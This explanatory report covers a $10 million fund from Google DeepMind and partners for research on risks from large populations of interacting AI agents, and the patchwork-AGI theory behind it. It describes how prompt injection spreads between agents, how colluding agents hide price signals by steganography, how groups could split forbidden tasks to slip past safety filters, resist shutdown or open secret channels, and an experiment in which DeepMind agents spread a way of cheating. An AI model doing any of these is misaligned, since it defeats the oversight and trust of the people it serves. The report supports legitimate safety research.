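# Google DeepMind's June 2026 work on risks from millions of interacting AI agents

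## What Google DeepMind announced, and why numbers of agents matter

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that carries out tasks over many steps with little human input. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot could only suggest. Technology companies have begun to offer agents to the general public. Waters (2026) reports in *Google Moves AI Agents into the Mainstream* that Google presented agents at its May 2026 I/O developer conference as a product strategy for Search, personal assistants and office software.

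On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind (Google's AI research laboratory) and four partner organisations announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents interacting. Millions of agents, belonging to different people and companies, may soon negotiate and trade with one another online. Their collective behaviour may have little to do with how each agent behaved when its developer tested it.

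### The fund and its backers

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the post that announced the fund, said that most safety evaluations examine one model in isolation. When large groups of agents interact, new collective behaviours can appear suddenly, and the company wrote that the tools to predict, measure and monitor such changes do not yet exist. It said the results might include an unpredictable flurry of economic activity and new security problems. The company hoped to fund research on both, and the post contained no new findings.

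Four other organisations back the funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, published the same day, briefly describes each.

- Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, that funds unconventional research in science and technology. It also runs the application process, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.
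- The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity, based in the UK, that supports research on making advanced AI better at cooperation.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research aimed at scientific and technological breakthroughs. Its Scaling Trust programme deals with secure coordination between agents.
- Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and supports the fund.

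Two of the five bodies belong to Google, which also sells agents. The grants go to academic and independent researchers. Google DeepMind said one reason for this arrangement is that safety standards should be transparent, which requires a diverse research community.

The joint call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites earlier work by three of the partners as its inspiration. A Google DeepMind paper discusses highly capable AI that emerges from a network of specialised agents. The thesis behind ARIA's programme covers secure contracts between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), is the broadest of the three and classifies the ways groups of agents can fail.

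On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review published an interview with two of the people involved. The technology site 3DNews covered the story for Russian readers on 12 June.

### Agents, principals and populations

Hammond and colleagues use "principal" for the individual or group, such as an organisation, that an agent acts for. They acknowledge that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear, and reserve "agent" for systems that are more autonomous and more goal-directed.

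An invented example shows why it matters whom each agent works for. Suppose Anna and Boris want the same model of bicycle, and each has told a shopping agent to wait for a good price. The shop's own sales agent raises the price by 1% after every ten requests for a quote, because frequent requests usually mean strong demand. Each shopping agent asks for a quote once an hour while the price is steady, and every ten minutes after it changes.

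The first ten requests take five hours. The price then goes up, and each shopping agent begins to ask six times an hour, so the shop's agent receives ten requests every fifty minutes. A day later the price has risen by about a third, though only two people want the bicycle and neither has bought it. The shop may well lose both sales.

None of the three agents has malfunctioned. If the shop had tested its agent on records of human customers, the pricing would have looked sensible, because few people ask for a quote six times an hour. The shopping agent would have looked like a patient buyer in a developer's test against a fixed price list. The climb in price is an emergent behaviour, a pattern in a group that no one can predict by testing its members one at a time.

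Anyone who knew both rules could work out the result with a pencil, so "emergent" does not imply anything mysterious. But nobody in the story knows both, because the shop cannot see how the shopping agents decide when to ask, and Anna and Boris cannot see how the shop sets its price. Agents built on language models are even harder to predict, because their behavior does not follow a one-line rule that somebody could look up.

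If one company had deployed all three agents, they would be a single-principal system, and its engineers could have watched the whole loop and changed one setting. The agents of Anna, Boris and the shop are a multi-principal system because different parties deployed them and no one is in charge of them all. Schmidt Sciences states that most current systems are still teams of agents under one principal, but that multi-principal systems are beginning to appear on shared digital infrastructure. The fund is for research on multi-principal systems.

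An agent population is all the agents that can affect one another through a shared digital environment, even if they never exchange messages. For example, if a third shopper's agent sent the shop enough requests, it would push up the price for Anna and Boris without contacting either of their agents.

### Why a million agents differ from a hundred

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents could interact with *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 agents and about 500 billion among a million. Increasing the number of agents 10,000 times therefore increases the number of possible pairs about 100 million times.

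Some behaviour needs more than two participants, such as agents forming a group against an outsider, so the table also counts possible groups of three. The last column shows how long it would take to test every pair once, one at a time, at one second per test.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three | Time to test every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 83 minutes |
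| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 167 billion | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 167 quadrillion | 15,800 years |

A developer could in principle test every pair of agents before release if there were a hundred of them, but not if there were a million. Faster computers would not help for long, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs to test.

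The count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because many of those million agents will be copies. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate software cheaply, which lets them spread the high cost of training a model over millions of instances. They expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use. With ten underlying models, there are only 55 kinds of pairing to test, including each model paired with itself. But two copies of one model can have different instructions, memories and tools, any of which can change how they interact. Copying also adds a danger, since agents that share a model share its weaknesses and may all fail in the same way at the same time.

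Real agents use only a fraction of the possible links between them. Most shopping agents, for example, will never encounter most others. What happens in a population therefore depends on its structure, meaning which links are in use, as well as its size.

Suppose 100 shopping agents follow the same rule as Anna's and Boris's, and all watch one bicycle shop. Together with the shop's agent, they form 5,050 possible pairs, but only 100 are in use, one linking each buyer to the shop. Once the price has moved, the shop's agent receives 600 requests an hour and raises the price every minute, which adds about 80% in an hour. If the same buyers are spread over fifty shops, two to each, there are still 100 links and every agent follows the same rule, but the change in who is connected to whom means each shop's price takes a day to rise by a third.

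In network science terms, the agents are nodes and the channels between them are connections. Hammond and colleagues expect three changes as AI systems replace people in networks. Agents are easy to copy, so the networks can be much larger. Interactions become faster because software communicates and acts more quickly than people. The networks may also become denser, with more connections for each node, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised program. The bicycle example depends on speed as much as on numbers, since a human shopper would have given up long before collecting thirty quotes.

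Size can also be a poor guide to where a network is weak. Hammond and colleagues cite earlier research on blackouts, which found that the power lines most likely to cause a grid to collapse are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Inspecting only the largest or busiest agents might similarly miss those most likely to cause a wider failure. The joint call therefore asks for models of how group behaviour varies with the pattern of connections and the mix of agents, as well as their number.

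### The reasons Shah and Fox gave

Rohin Shah directs Google DeepMind's research on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level general ability. James Fox leads the Science of Trustworthy AI programme at Schmidt Sciences. Both explained the fund to MIT Technology Review for its article *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*.

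Shah's main reason was that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". Taken literally, this is an overstatement. Computer scientists have studied coordination among software agents for decades, as Hammond and colleagues note, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own post that foundational frameworks for multi-agent safety exist. The remark is more accurate for large populations of agents built on today's language models and deployed by many parties, because researchers have far less research to draw on there.

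The money is meant to start that work outside the technology companies. MIT Technology Review observed that ten million dollars is small compared with the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams. Shah answered that academics can look much further ahead and take up questions that no one in an industry laboratory is thinking much about.

Shah also wanted to move quickly, thinking in June 2026 that in a few months agents would be working throughout the economy in numbers large enough to make the risks a real concern. This urgency is in tension with the case for academic patience. The partners planned to name the winners in autumn 2026, for projects lasting one or two years, so by Shah's estimate most of the results would arrive after mass deployment had begun. The grants can still produce knowledge and tools for later use, but they could do little to prepare anyone for the first mass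 deployments.

Shah and Fox mostly described familiar harms at a larger scale: scams, cyberattacks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent follows them. Shah anticipates harms by looking at what people do to one another online now and asking what the agent version would be. Fox described the internet as a digital commons that society depends on, and spoke of keeping it from sliding into anarchy. When the reporter raised widespread economic collapse, Shah ruled it out by the end of the year and then, laughing, for "a while after that".

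Researchers who start from present-day crime will tend to find agent versions of it. That method helps less with patterns like the bicycle price, where nobody intends any harm. For those, Shah offered a comparison with human institutions, which can do things that no individual can. Fox added that agents built on language models do not always act rationally, which limits how much researchers can predict from theory that assumes they do. Both concluded that researchers would have to run large numbers of agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do.

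Refael Angel, co-founder of the Israeli cybersecurity firm Akeyless, gave the plan a qualified welcome. He told MIT Technology Review that earlier approaches to security assumed a machine running human-written software that did fixed things along fixed paths. An agent improvises, and one sentence buried in a document can hijack it. Angel was glad that the money would go beyond a single laboratory, but warned that safety researchers can neglect dull problems that already exist in favour of exotic ones that may never arrive. His criticism partly applies to the fund, because its rules leave the defence of individual agents against prompt injection to other programmes. Fox answered this kind of doubt by saying that several risks that were hypothetical a few years ago have since become real.

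Google DeepMind released more work on agents within three months of announcing the fund. On 18 June 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) presented the AI Control Roadmap, a security plan for the agents Google runs internally, and *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a framework for policymakers in which multi-agent systems are one layer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, published on 8 September, reported an experiment in which 100 of the company's agents worked on mathematical conjectures and a method of cheating spread among them within half an hour.

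## What the fund asks researchers to find out

The call for proposals covers four research areas: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight and control. Schmidt Sciences describes the questions under each area as guidance, so applicants may propose others that serve the same aims. One proposal can span several areas, though the funders will favour depth over breadth.

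### Testbeds

A testbed is a closed, repeatable environment in which researchers run agents and measure what they do. Google DeepMind's examples are virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and workflows that cross several organisations. A marketplace testbed might hold fifty bicycle shops and a few thousand shopping agents, each with a budget, a memory of past purchases and a browser that reaches only the simulated shops. Researchers could count how often prices spiral out of control, then change one rule at a time to see which changes prevent it.

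The funders want researchers to study populations of agents that are built on frontier models (the most capable models available) and interact over long periods. The agents should have realistic tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate. The funders say earlier research made important progress, but it often used simpler settings, such as short games with fixed moves.

On realism, the funders cite *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, in which Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can excel at a benchmark, a large set of automatically graded tasks, without having the underlying ability. They want evaluators to also give agents long, complex tasks in real settings, and have started a project called CRUX to do so regularly. They admit that people easily dismiss such tests as unscientific. A testbed has to avoid that objection. A second team must be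 able to repeat the run, but the real web changes from day to day.

The funders set five requirements:

- **Scalable.** Can the testbed hold a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge?
- **High-fidelity.** Do its agents behave like frontier agents, or only like rough simplifications of them?
- **Externally valid.** Under what real conditions should anyone trust the results, and under what conditions not?
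- **Safe and secure.** Can researchers provoke dangerous group behaviour without letting it out?
- **Reproducible.** Can another team recreate the same conditions and compare a different method?

It is hard for a simulation to be both large and realistic, mainly because of cost. If a frontier agent costs $1 an hour to run, a thousand of them would cost $168,000 for a week. Agents built on language models act a little differently each time, so a researcher testing a safeguard might want ten runs with it and ten without. Those runs would cost about $3.4 million, more than three times the largest grant of $1 million.

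One remedy the funders suggest is filling the simulation with smaller, "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. If a distilled agent cost a hundredth as much, the same twenty runs would cost about $34,000. Researchers would first have to show that distilled agents behave enough like frontier agents, for example by running 100 of each in the same market and comparing the prices. Similar results at that size would be encouraging, but they would not guarantee similar results with 10,000 agents, where new behaviour may appear. Distilled models may also lack the rare skills that matter most for safety, such as hiding a signal in an ordinary message.

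External validity may be even harder to achieve. The funders would like researchers to design and check testbeds using data from real deployments. For example, a team could build a simulated market from one month's records and see whether it predicts the next month's prices. Companies hold most such records. They cannot lead a project, but they may join one as partners, which could give academics access to the data.

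The funders put testbeds first because, without them, progress in the other areas is hard to evaluate or compare. For example, a program might look for collusion, meaning coordination between agents that harms people outside their group. In a live market, nobody knows which agents are colluding, so the cases the program misses can't be counted. In a testbed, researchers can plant twenty colluding agents and see how many the program finds. They can also count false alarms. Among 10,000 agents there are about 50 million pairs, so a program that wrongly flagged one innocent pair in a thousand would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

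One PhD fellow is already planning work of this kind, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The fellow will build a testbed and oversight tools, including "honeypot" agents that act as bait to reveal patterns of collusion.

Applicants in all four areas had the same deadline, and no project may last more than two years, so teams that need a testbed may start before the new ones exist. The funders partly allow for this by encouraging joint projects and inviting other applicants to say what testbeds they need.

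### The science of agent networks

This area concerns how the traits of individual agents, and the links between them, produce results for the whole group. One question is whether a developer can predict how a thousand agents will behave together from knowing how capable each one is, how readily it cooperates and how easily others can manipulate it.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on bring home a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. Testing each boat on its own would have rated ninety of them well but missed the pressure on those ninety to change. A comparable study would vary the share of cooperative agents in a market from none to all, let their owners switch to whichever kind earned more, and record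 whether cooperation survived.

The funders also want to know how attacks spread between agents. An attacker who hijacks one agent may be able to use its messages to hijack others, and how the attack spreads may depend on the number of agents. For example, if each agent in a market deals with a random 1% of the others, a hijacked agent could send a malicious message to all its contacts. If each recipient has a one-in-ten chance of obeying the message and passing it on, a hijacked agent in a larger market would, on average, hijack more of its contacts.

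In a population of 800, a hijacked agent has about eight contacts and hijacks 0.8 of them on average, so the attack shrinks at each step and reaches about five agents in all. In a population of 1,200, a hijacked agent has about twelve contacts and hijacks 1.2 of them on average, so the attack grows. It may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it will reach roughly 30% of the population, or about 370 agents. The second population is only 50% larger, and its agents are no easier to hijack.

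Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition, as when water freezes. The funders ask for models that predict these changes from the size of a population, its mix of agents, how they are connected, and what abilities and tools they have. To test a model, a researcher could use runs with 200, 400 and 800 agents to predict the population size at which the change will occur, then check the prediction with a run of 1,200. A warning sign that appears before the change would be especially useful to anyone monitoring a real population.

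The fund also asks when a group counts as an agent in its own right. The funders use "collective agent" for a group with coherent goals, strategies or abilities that nobody could predict by studying its members separately. The bicycle market would probably not qualify, because if the shop switched off its pricing rule, the price would stay where it was and none of the agents would look for another way to raise it. A group with something like a goal would tend to find another way to reach the same result. Researchers could test for this by blocking one way, or replacing some of the members, and seeing whether the group recovers.

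Existing definitions are hard to use in practice. Some need infeasibly many observations and interventions, according to the funders, and others depend on simplified descriptions that are hard to apply to real systems. The number of possible interventions grows so quickly with group size that testing the removal of every combination of members from a group of thirty would take more than a billion runs. The funders therefore want definitions that come with a practical way to measure what they define.

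A group of agents may be able to do dangerous things that its members cannot, whether or not the group is itself an agent. The funders list resisting shutdown, setting up secret channels, gathering resources, and splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Researchers could study task-splitting by giving a group requests that a single agent reliably refuses and counting how often the group completes them without triggering any member's safety filter.

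### Agent infrastructure

Agent infrastructure means the shared protocols that agents use to identify themselves, communicate, build reputations and make commitments. One example is A2A, which agents use to message each other. The funders say that such protocols are emerging quickly and that their designers tend to put usefulness before security. Each new user makes a protocol more valuable to the others, so a flawed one may soon be hard to replace. The funders therefore prefer work that tests and strengthens existing protocols over designs for replacements.

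Identity is difficult because agents are easy to copy. Suppose a travel company runs 500 copies of one agent, and one copy leaks a customer's passport number. A booking site could ban only that copy, but the other 499 may have the same fault. If it bans them all, 499 other customers may lose their bookings even though their agents leaked nothing. Developers can also update an agent or merge it with another, and it is then unclear whether the old identity still applies. Researchers could test several rules for revoking identities in a testbed and measure the leaks and disruption under each.

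Provenance concerns where an output came from and whether the agent behind it had the authority to produce it. For example, a shop might want proof that a shopping agent is allowed to spend $500. If the agent's actual limit is $900, its owner would not want to reveal that, because the shop might then ask for $900. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, could satisfy both. The funders also mention watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark a text as the work of a particular model. A simple experiment would have three other agents rewrite a watermarked text in turn, then check whether the watermark can still be detected.

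The funders ask what information should feed into an agent's reputation, how to combine it, and how to make the result hard to manipulate. Reputation works among people partly because a good name takes time to replace. Suppose a fraudulent sale earns an agent's operator $200, and it costs $50 in honest trading to make buyers trust a new identity. The operator can cheat, abandon the identity and start again, gaining $150 each time. One operator can also create many identities that recommend one another, which is called a Sybil attack. To test a reputation system, researchers could offer prizes to people who sell bad goods under a good rating, then revise the system and repeat the contest.

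Commitments matter when two agents would both gain from restraint but neither can trust the other. For example, two companies' agents may be slowing down a shared database with constant requests. Each company would accept a limit of 100 requests an hour if the other did. Each could leave the decision to a small program whose code the other can read, with the rule "keep to the limit if the other program has this same rule". Neither company could gain by cheating, because a program with a different rule would lose the other's cooperation, so no court or platform would have to enforce the agreement.

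Letting the other side read an agent's program works only if that program is the one that runs. It could also make a threat believable, and the funders list threats and malicious delegates among the dangers to guard against. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post by Emanuel Tewolde on infrastructure for cooperation between agents. According to the foundation's home page, Tewolde introduced CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms meant to help agents cooperate.

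### Oversight of agent populations

The last area covers agent populations already in use, where an overseer may see only part of what happens. A platform might record the messages agents send through it, but not their private instructions or the messages they exchange elsewhere. The funders want methods that work under these conditions and, ideally, protect users' privacy.

One task is to detect collusion even when agents disguise it. Agents might use steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking content. For example, two sellers' agents could signal their next price through the greeting they choose in a public advertisement. Researchers could train some agents to do this and give a detection program only the advertisements and prices. They could then measure how much of that data the program needs to distinguish the colluding agents from honest sellers who happen to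 charge the same price.

The fund also asks researchers to trace failures to their source. If one agent asks a second to arrange a delivery, the second hires a third, and the parcel goes to the wrong country, the fault may lie with any of them or in the way they passed on the address. To test a tracing tool, a researcher could plant a known error at one point in many such chains and check how often the tool finds it. The funders also want displays that let a person explore a running population of agents and see which are working for which others.

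The bicycle market with 100 buyers shows how simple limits could help once a problem has started. The shop's agent received 600 requests an hour, and the price rose by about 80% in an hour. Limiting each buyer to one request an hour would slow the rise to about 10% an hour. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity when some measure passes a threshold. If the shop's agent had to stop and call a person after a 5% rise, the climb would end within about five minutes. The circuit breaker would also halt the price when demand really had jumped, so a study should count unnecessary stops as well as disasters avoided.

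The shop can impose these limits on its own agent but not on other shops' agents. The funders therefore ask for research on mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested parties have reason to behave well. They also ask for research on "AI control", methods for using an AI model safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. Researchers have mostly developed these methods for one organisation's models. The funders ask how to extend them to agents that belong to organisations with limited trust in one another and that may work together against the controls.

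### What the fund leaves out

The funders exclude ten kinds of work. They give three reasons: other programmes already support it, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the technical focus of the call. For seven of the exclusions, the table gives invented examples of projects that would and would not qualify.

| Exclusion | A project outside the scope | A related project that could qualify |
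|---|---|---|
| Safety of single agents | A filter against hidden instructions in web pages | A study of how hijacked agents hijack those of other companies |
| Cooperation tested only on individuals or pairs | Training an agent to share fairly with one partner | Placing 1,000 such agents in a mixed market and measuring the results |
| Solutions that need one deployer | A supervisor that can shut down every agent | A warning system that works between rival companies' agents |
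| Toy systems | Two programs playing a simple game of trust | The same game, with a credible way to extend the result to realistic agents |
| Unequal access to agents | A tool to help people with weak agents bargain against strong ones | A model of how a mix of weak and strong agents affects stability |
| Non-technical work | An essay on whether groups can be guilty | Software that traces a failure through a chain of agents |
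| Standard tools applied unchanged | Star ratings copied from a site for human sellers | A rating system designed for agents that owners can copy |

The other three exclusions are work that mainly makes agents more capable, AI that helps people cooperate with one another, and commercial products.

The fund excludes solutions that require a single deployer, which rules out the easiest remedies. In the experiment with 100 mathematical agents that The Next Web reported, Google DeepMind ran all the agents and could change the rules for every one, but nobody has that power over a public market. The exclusion keeps researchers on the problem the fund exists to study, but it also leaves out remedies for most multi-agent systems in use today, which still have a single deployer.

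The fund excludes toy systems, a clear change from some earlier work in the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest in 2023. The contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations for agents that learn by trial and error, and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Under the new rules, a similar project would need a convincing way to apply its results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memories.

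That demand is reasonable, since a result about simple programs may not hold for agents that can talk their way around a rule. But simple games cost little to run, and researchers can often prove exactly what will happen in them. The new requirement favours teams that can afford to run frontier models.

The funders exclude research on unequal access, and so set aside the question of who benefits. A market could be stable even while people with the best agents win almost every bargain. The funders consider this subject related to multi-agent safety but part of a separate research agenda. Legal scholars and philosophers can take part if their work has a technical element or a plausible path to real-world technical use. In its answers to applicants' questions, Schmidt Sciences says that research advocating a particular law or policy is out of scope. A team could therefore study whether markets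 become unstable above a certain density of agents, but could not use its grant to campaign for a legal limit.

Shah and Fox told MIT Technology Review that prompt injection is one of the main dangers. The fund excludes work on defending individual agents against it but covers attacks that spread from agent to agent. The funders cite earlier research on such attacks.

Research on individual agents is harder to separate from research on whole systems in practice than on paper. In the market of 1,200 agents, the attack grew because each hijacked agent hijacked 1.2 others on average. A filter that cut the chance of obeying a malicious message from 10% to 8% would lower that number to 0.96, and the attack would die out. Cutting each agent's contacts from twelve to nine would also end the attack, by lowering the number to 0.9. The fund's scope includes the limit on contacts but not the filter,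 because the filter is a defence for individual agents. A study of how good filters must be to protect a whole population would probably qualify, because it evaluates the system.

The exclusion is therefore a reasonable division of labour, as long as someone else pays for the filters. AI Agent Traps, Google DeepMind's own research on this, examines the weaknesses of agents in hostile environments. Readers of the interview could still have misunderstood what the fund would pay for.

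### Money, terms and awards

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory or tightly focused work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects. The partners may spend up to $10 million, which would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. A mix of five at $1 million and sixteen at $300,000 would support 21 projects, or about five for each area. Smaller grants would allow more projects.

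Universities, research institutes and other nonprofit organisations anywhere in the world can lead a project. Independent researchers can apply, but must find an eligible nonprofit to manage the money. The grants can pay for students, engineers and cloud computing. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 10% in the projects it funds.

Schmidt Sciences normally pays for long projects one year at a time, and each further payment depends on progress. This lets it stop a failing project early, but it could also make teams wary of work that may show nothing for eighteen months. Schmidt Sciences can pay more in advance where a university's rules or local law require it.

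The selection criteria are fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost. Applicants must also show "philanthropic fit" by explaining why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Each funder may apply its own considerations and attach conditions to the awards it pays for.

Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and Schmidt Sciences expected to notify applicants in the autumn. The partners had announced no awards by early December, though applicants may have heard privately.

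### Criticisms of the fund

The fund is small compared with some of Google's other giving and with Google DeepMind's own research budgets. *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) announced $36 million from Google.org for climate and health projects, an average of about $2.1 million per organisation. The total is more than three times the maximum size of the multi-agent fund.

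Compared with other AI safety funding, up to $10 million for multi-agent safety alone looks like a substantial increase. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. One of them, at the University of Toronto, concerned how agents built on language models punish one another's bad behaviour. Researchers also seem ready to use the new fund, since the Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 14 PhD fellowships in 2026, 35% more than the year before.

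Shah's point about academics' long view is more persuasive for some parts of the agenda than for others. A few researchers with modest budgets could make progress on defining collective agency or find a flaw in an identity protocol, but large simulations need more money because running the agents is expensive. The fund's size is therefore most likely to limit work on testbeds, which the funders give the highest priority.

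Google has drawn criticism for both selling agents and sponsoring research on their dangers. *Google DeepMind tiene miedo de sus propios agentes* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, complained that the company first sold the market a utopia of agents and only then offered money to simulate the apocalypse. It also asked whether the risks had not been obvious from the first slide of Google's developer conference.

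The timing supports part of this complaint. Google presented its agents in May and announced the fund in June, so the research could not have informed those products. But the timing is an argument for having started sooner, and cancelling the fund would not help. Whether Google can influence the results matters more.

Some of the terms protect researchers. Grants go to nonprofits, Schmidt Sciences typically lets those who do the work own it, and three of the five partners are independent of Google. But the partners consider applications jointly, and Google could attach conditions to any award it funds itself. The announcements give the fund's total but not each partner's share, so outsiders cannot tell how many projects will depend on Google's money. Publishing the conditions along with the awards would settle much of the doubt.

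Google DeepMind says no laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone. Refael Angel agreed that no laboratory should write the standards everyone else has to trust. Outside grants address that concern better than more research inside Google would.

Angel's warning that present-day problems are being neglected is harder to answer, because the funders have partly chosen to leave such problems alone. They expect the market to deal with some risks and want to fund research on those it will miss. A company that loses money when someone hijacks its agent has a reason to buy protection, and security firms such as Angel's have a reason to sell it. Nobody has the same incentive to protect a whole population of agents, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

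That reasoning is sound if companies buy the protection. If many of them delay, weak individual agents will make the whole population easier to attack, and a fund that excludes defences for individual agents can do little about it. Some of the agenda is closer to Angel's concerns, especially the work on revoking an agent's identity and on testing protocols already in use. The funders can also argue that group risks are no longer unusual. The Cooperative AI Foundation called recent safety incidents "notably multi-agent" when it introduced an August 2026 post by its research strategist, Will Anderson.

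## Theory: general ability arising from networks of specialised agents

The fund asks whether a group of agents can have abilities that none of its members has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first appear in a network of specialised agents, before any single model has it. They call such a network a patchwork AGI. Their paper is the Google DeepMind work that helped inspire the fund's call for proposals.

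Most AI safety methods assume that one company will build an AGI and can test and correct it before release. A patchwork AGI might have thousands of developers, none of whom set out to build it.

### The argument for patchwork AGI

The argument begins with the uneven skills of AI models. A model can solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Tomašev and colleagues add that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. That figure is already out of date, which matters for the argument because a network adds less as its best member improves.

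Agents built on the same few models can end up with different specialities, because developers give each agent its own tools and scaffolding, the software that controls the order of its steps. Scaffolding for legal work, for example, should make an agent better at legal work, perhaps at the expense of other tasks.

Cost also encourages specialisation. The most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support many inexpensive specialised agents, with other software sending each task to a suitable one.

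Specialised agents also need to find and instruct one another, which protocols such as A2A let them do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. The authors suggest that the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

The final step is delegation, in which an agent that cannot do a task passes it to one that can, or divides it and passes on the parts. With enough agents connected, the network might handle every kind of task that people routinely do, which is Tomašev and colleagues' standard for AGI. They compare the network to a research institute, which can solve problems that no single scientist could. The agents might work together like the staff of a firm, or each might pursue its own ends in a market where prices coordinate them. Eric Drexler made a similar case in 2019 for networks of AI services with limited tasks.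 Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on the implications for safety.

Their example is a financial report that takes four agents to produce. In the version below, an investor wants to know how a bicycle manufacturer is doing. The figures are invented.

| Agent | What it can do | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plan, delegate and write | Divides up the request and writes the report |
| B | Search the web | Finds three annual filings, and news that a rival has closed |
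| C | Read long documents | Extracts revenue of $40 million, $46 million and $50.6 million |
| D | Run code | Calculates growth of 15%, then 10% |

Agent A can then report that growth is slowing even though a competitor has left the market. B could not have extracted the revenue, C did not know about the competitor, and D could not have found the filings.

However, all four agents could be copies of one model with different tools, and a single copy with all four tools might write the report alone. The case for a network is stronger when nobody can give one agent everything it needs. Suppose C works for a credit agency with confidential records, and D works for a bank that keeps its risk calculations secret. The investor would then need both agents, however capable A became. Patchwork AGI is therefore most plausible in multi-principal systems, where different owners control the information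 or tools that a task requires.

Long chains of delegation also accumulate mistakes. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks the work, about 81% of the reports will be right. A chain of twenty such steps would succeed only 36% of the time. To be usefully general, a network would need good ways to catch errors as well as a wide range of skills.

### Timing and detection

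Tomašev and colleagues think the timing depends on the economics of adoption as well as technical progress. Suppose agent A could extract the revenue figures itself for $5, while C charges $1. If finding C, explaining the job and checking the result costs $6, A will do the work itself. If a shared protocol cuts that cost to 50 cents, A can save $3.50 by delegating the job, which adds a link to the network without either agent becoming more skilled.

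While such costs stay high, the network remains sparse and general ability emerges more slowly. Similarly, companies had to reorganise before electricity and information technology made them much more productive. If the costs fell close to zero, the network might become dense faster than anyone could build safeguards for it. A better orchestrator, meaning an agent that assigns work to others, could also cause a sudden jump in general ability by finding useful combinations of agents that had been available for months. The authors do not consider an orchestrator essential, because agents could also find one another directly or buy each other's services.

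People might supply some of the missing skills, for example by inspecting a building or signing for a parcel. One could object that this makes the idea trivial, because a network that includes capable people can already do almost anything. The authors reply that what matters is who sets the goals. If the agents choose the objective and hire people only for narrow tasks, they would count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

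A developer who tested each agent separately would miss all of this. Agent C might pass every safety test because it can only read documents, and every other agent in the network might pass for a similar reason. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make a related economic argument in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that tests of AI systems working alone miss the thresholds at which coordination between them transforms an economy.

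Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also watch for stable groups of agents that exchange a great deal of information and act as an "intelligence core". In a population of 10,000, for example, forty agents might keep passing the hardest jobs among themselves for months. General ability may emerge without a clear starting point, so monitors would have to follow trends as well as set thresholds.

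A fair test for such a core would compare the forty agents with the best single agent, given the same tools, information and computing budget. The group's success on a hard task would not be enough, because if the single agent did equally well, the result would show the value of the resources but not any collective ability.

### Markets with built-in safeguards

The authors propose to govern how agents deal with one another, in addition to making each agent safe. Their plan has four layers: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. They expect every safeguard to fail sometimes and hope that another layer will catch what it misses.

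To enter the market, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner, as would any agents it created. A tamper-resistant log would record transactions and decisions so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it malicious or negligent. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, would release payment only if the work met the agreed conditions. An ordinary program cannot judge the quality of work such as a financial report, so an AI judge would do this, and it would also need protection from manipulation.

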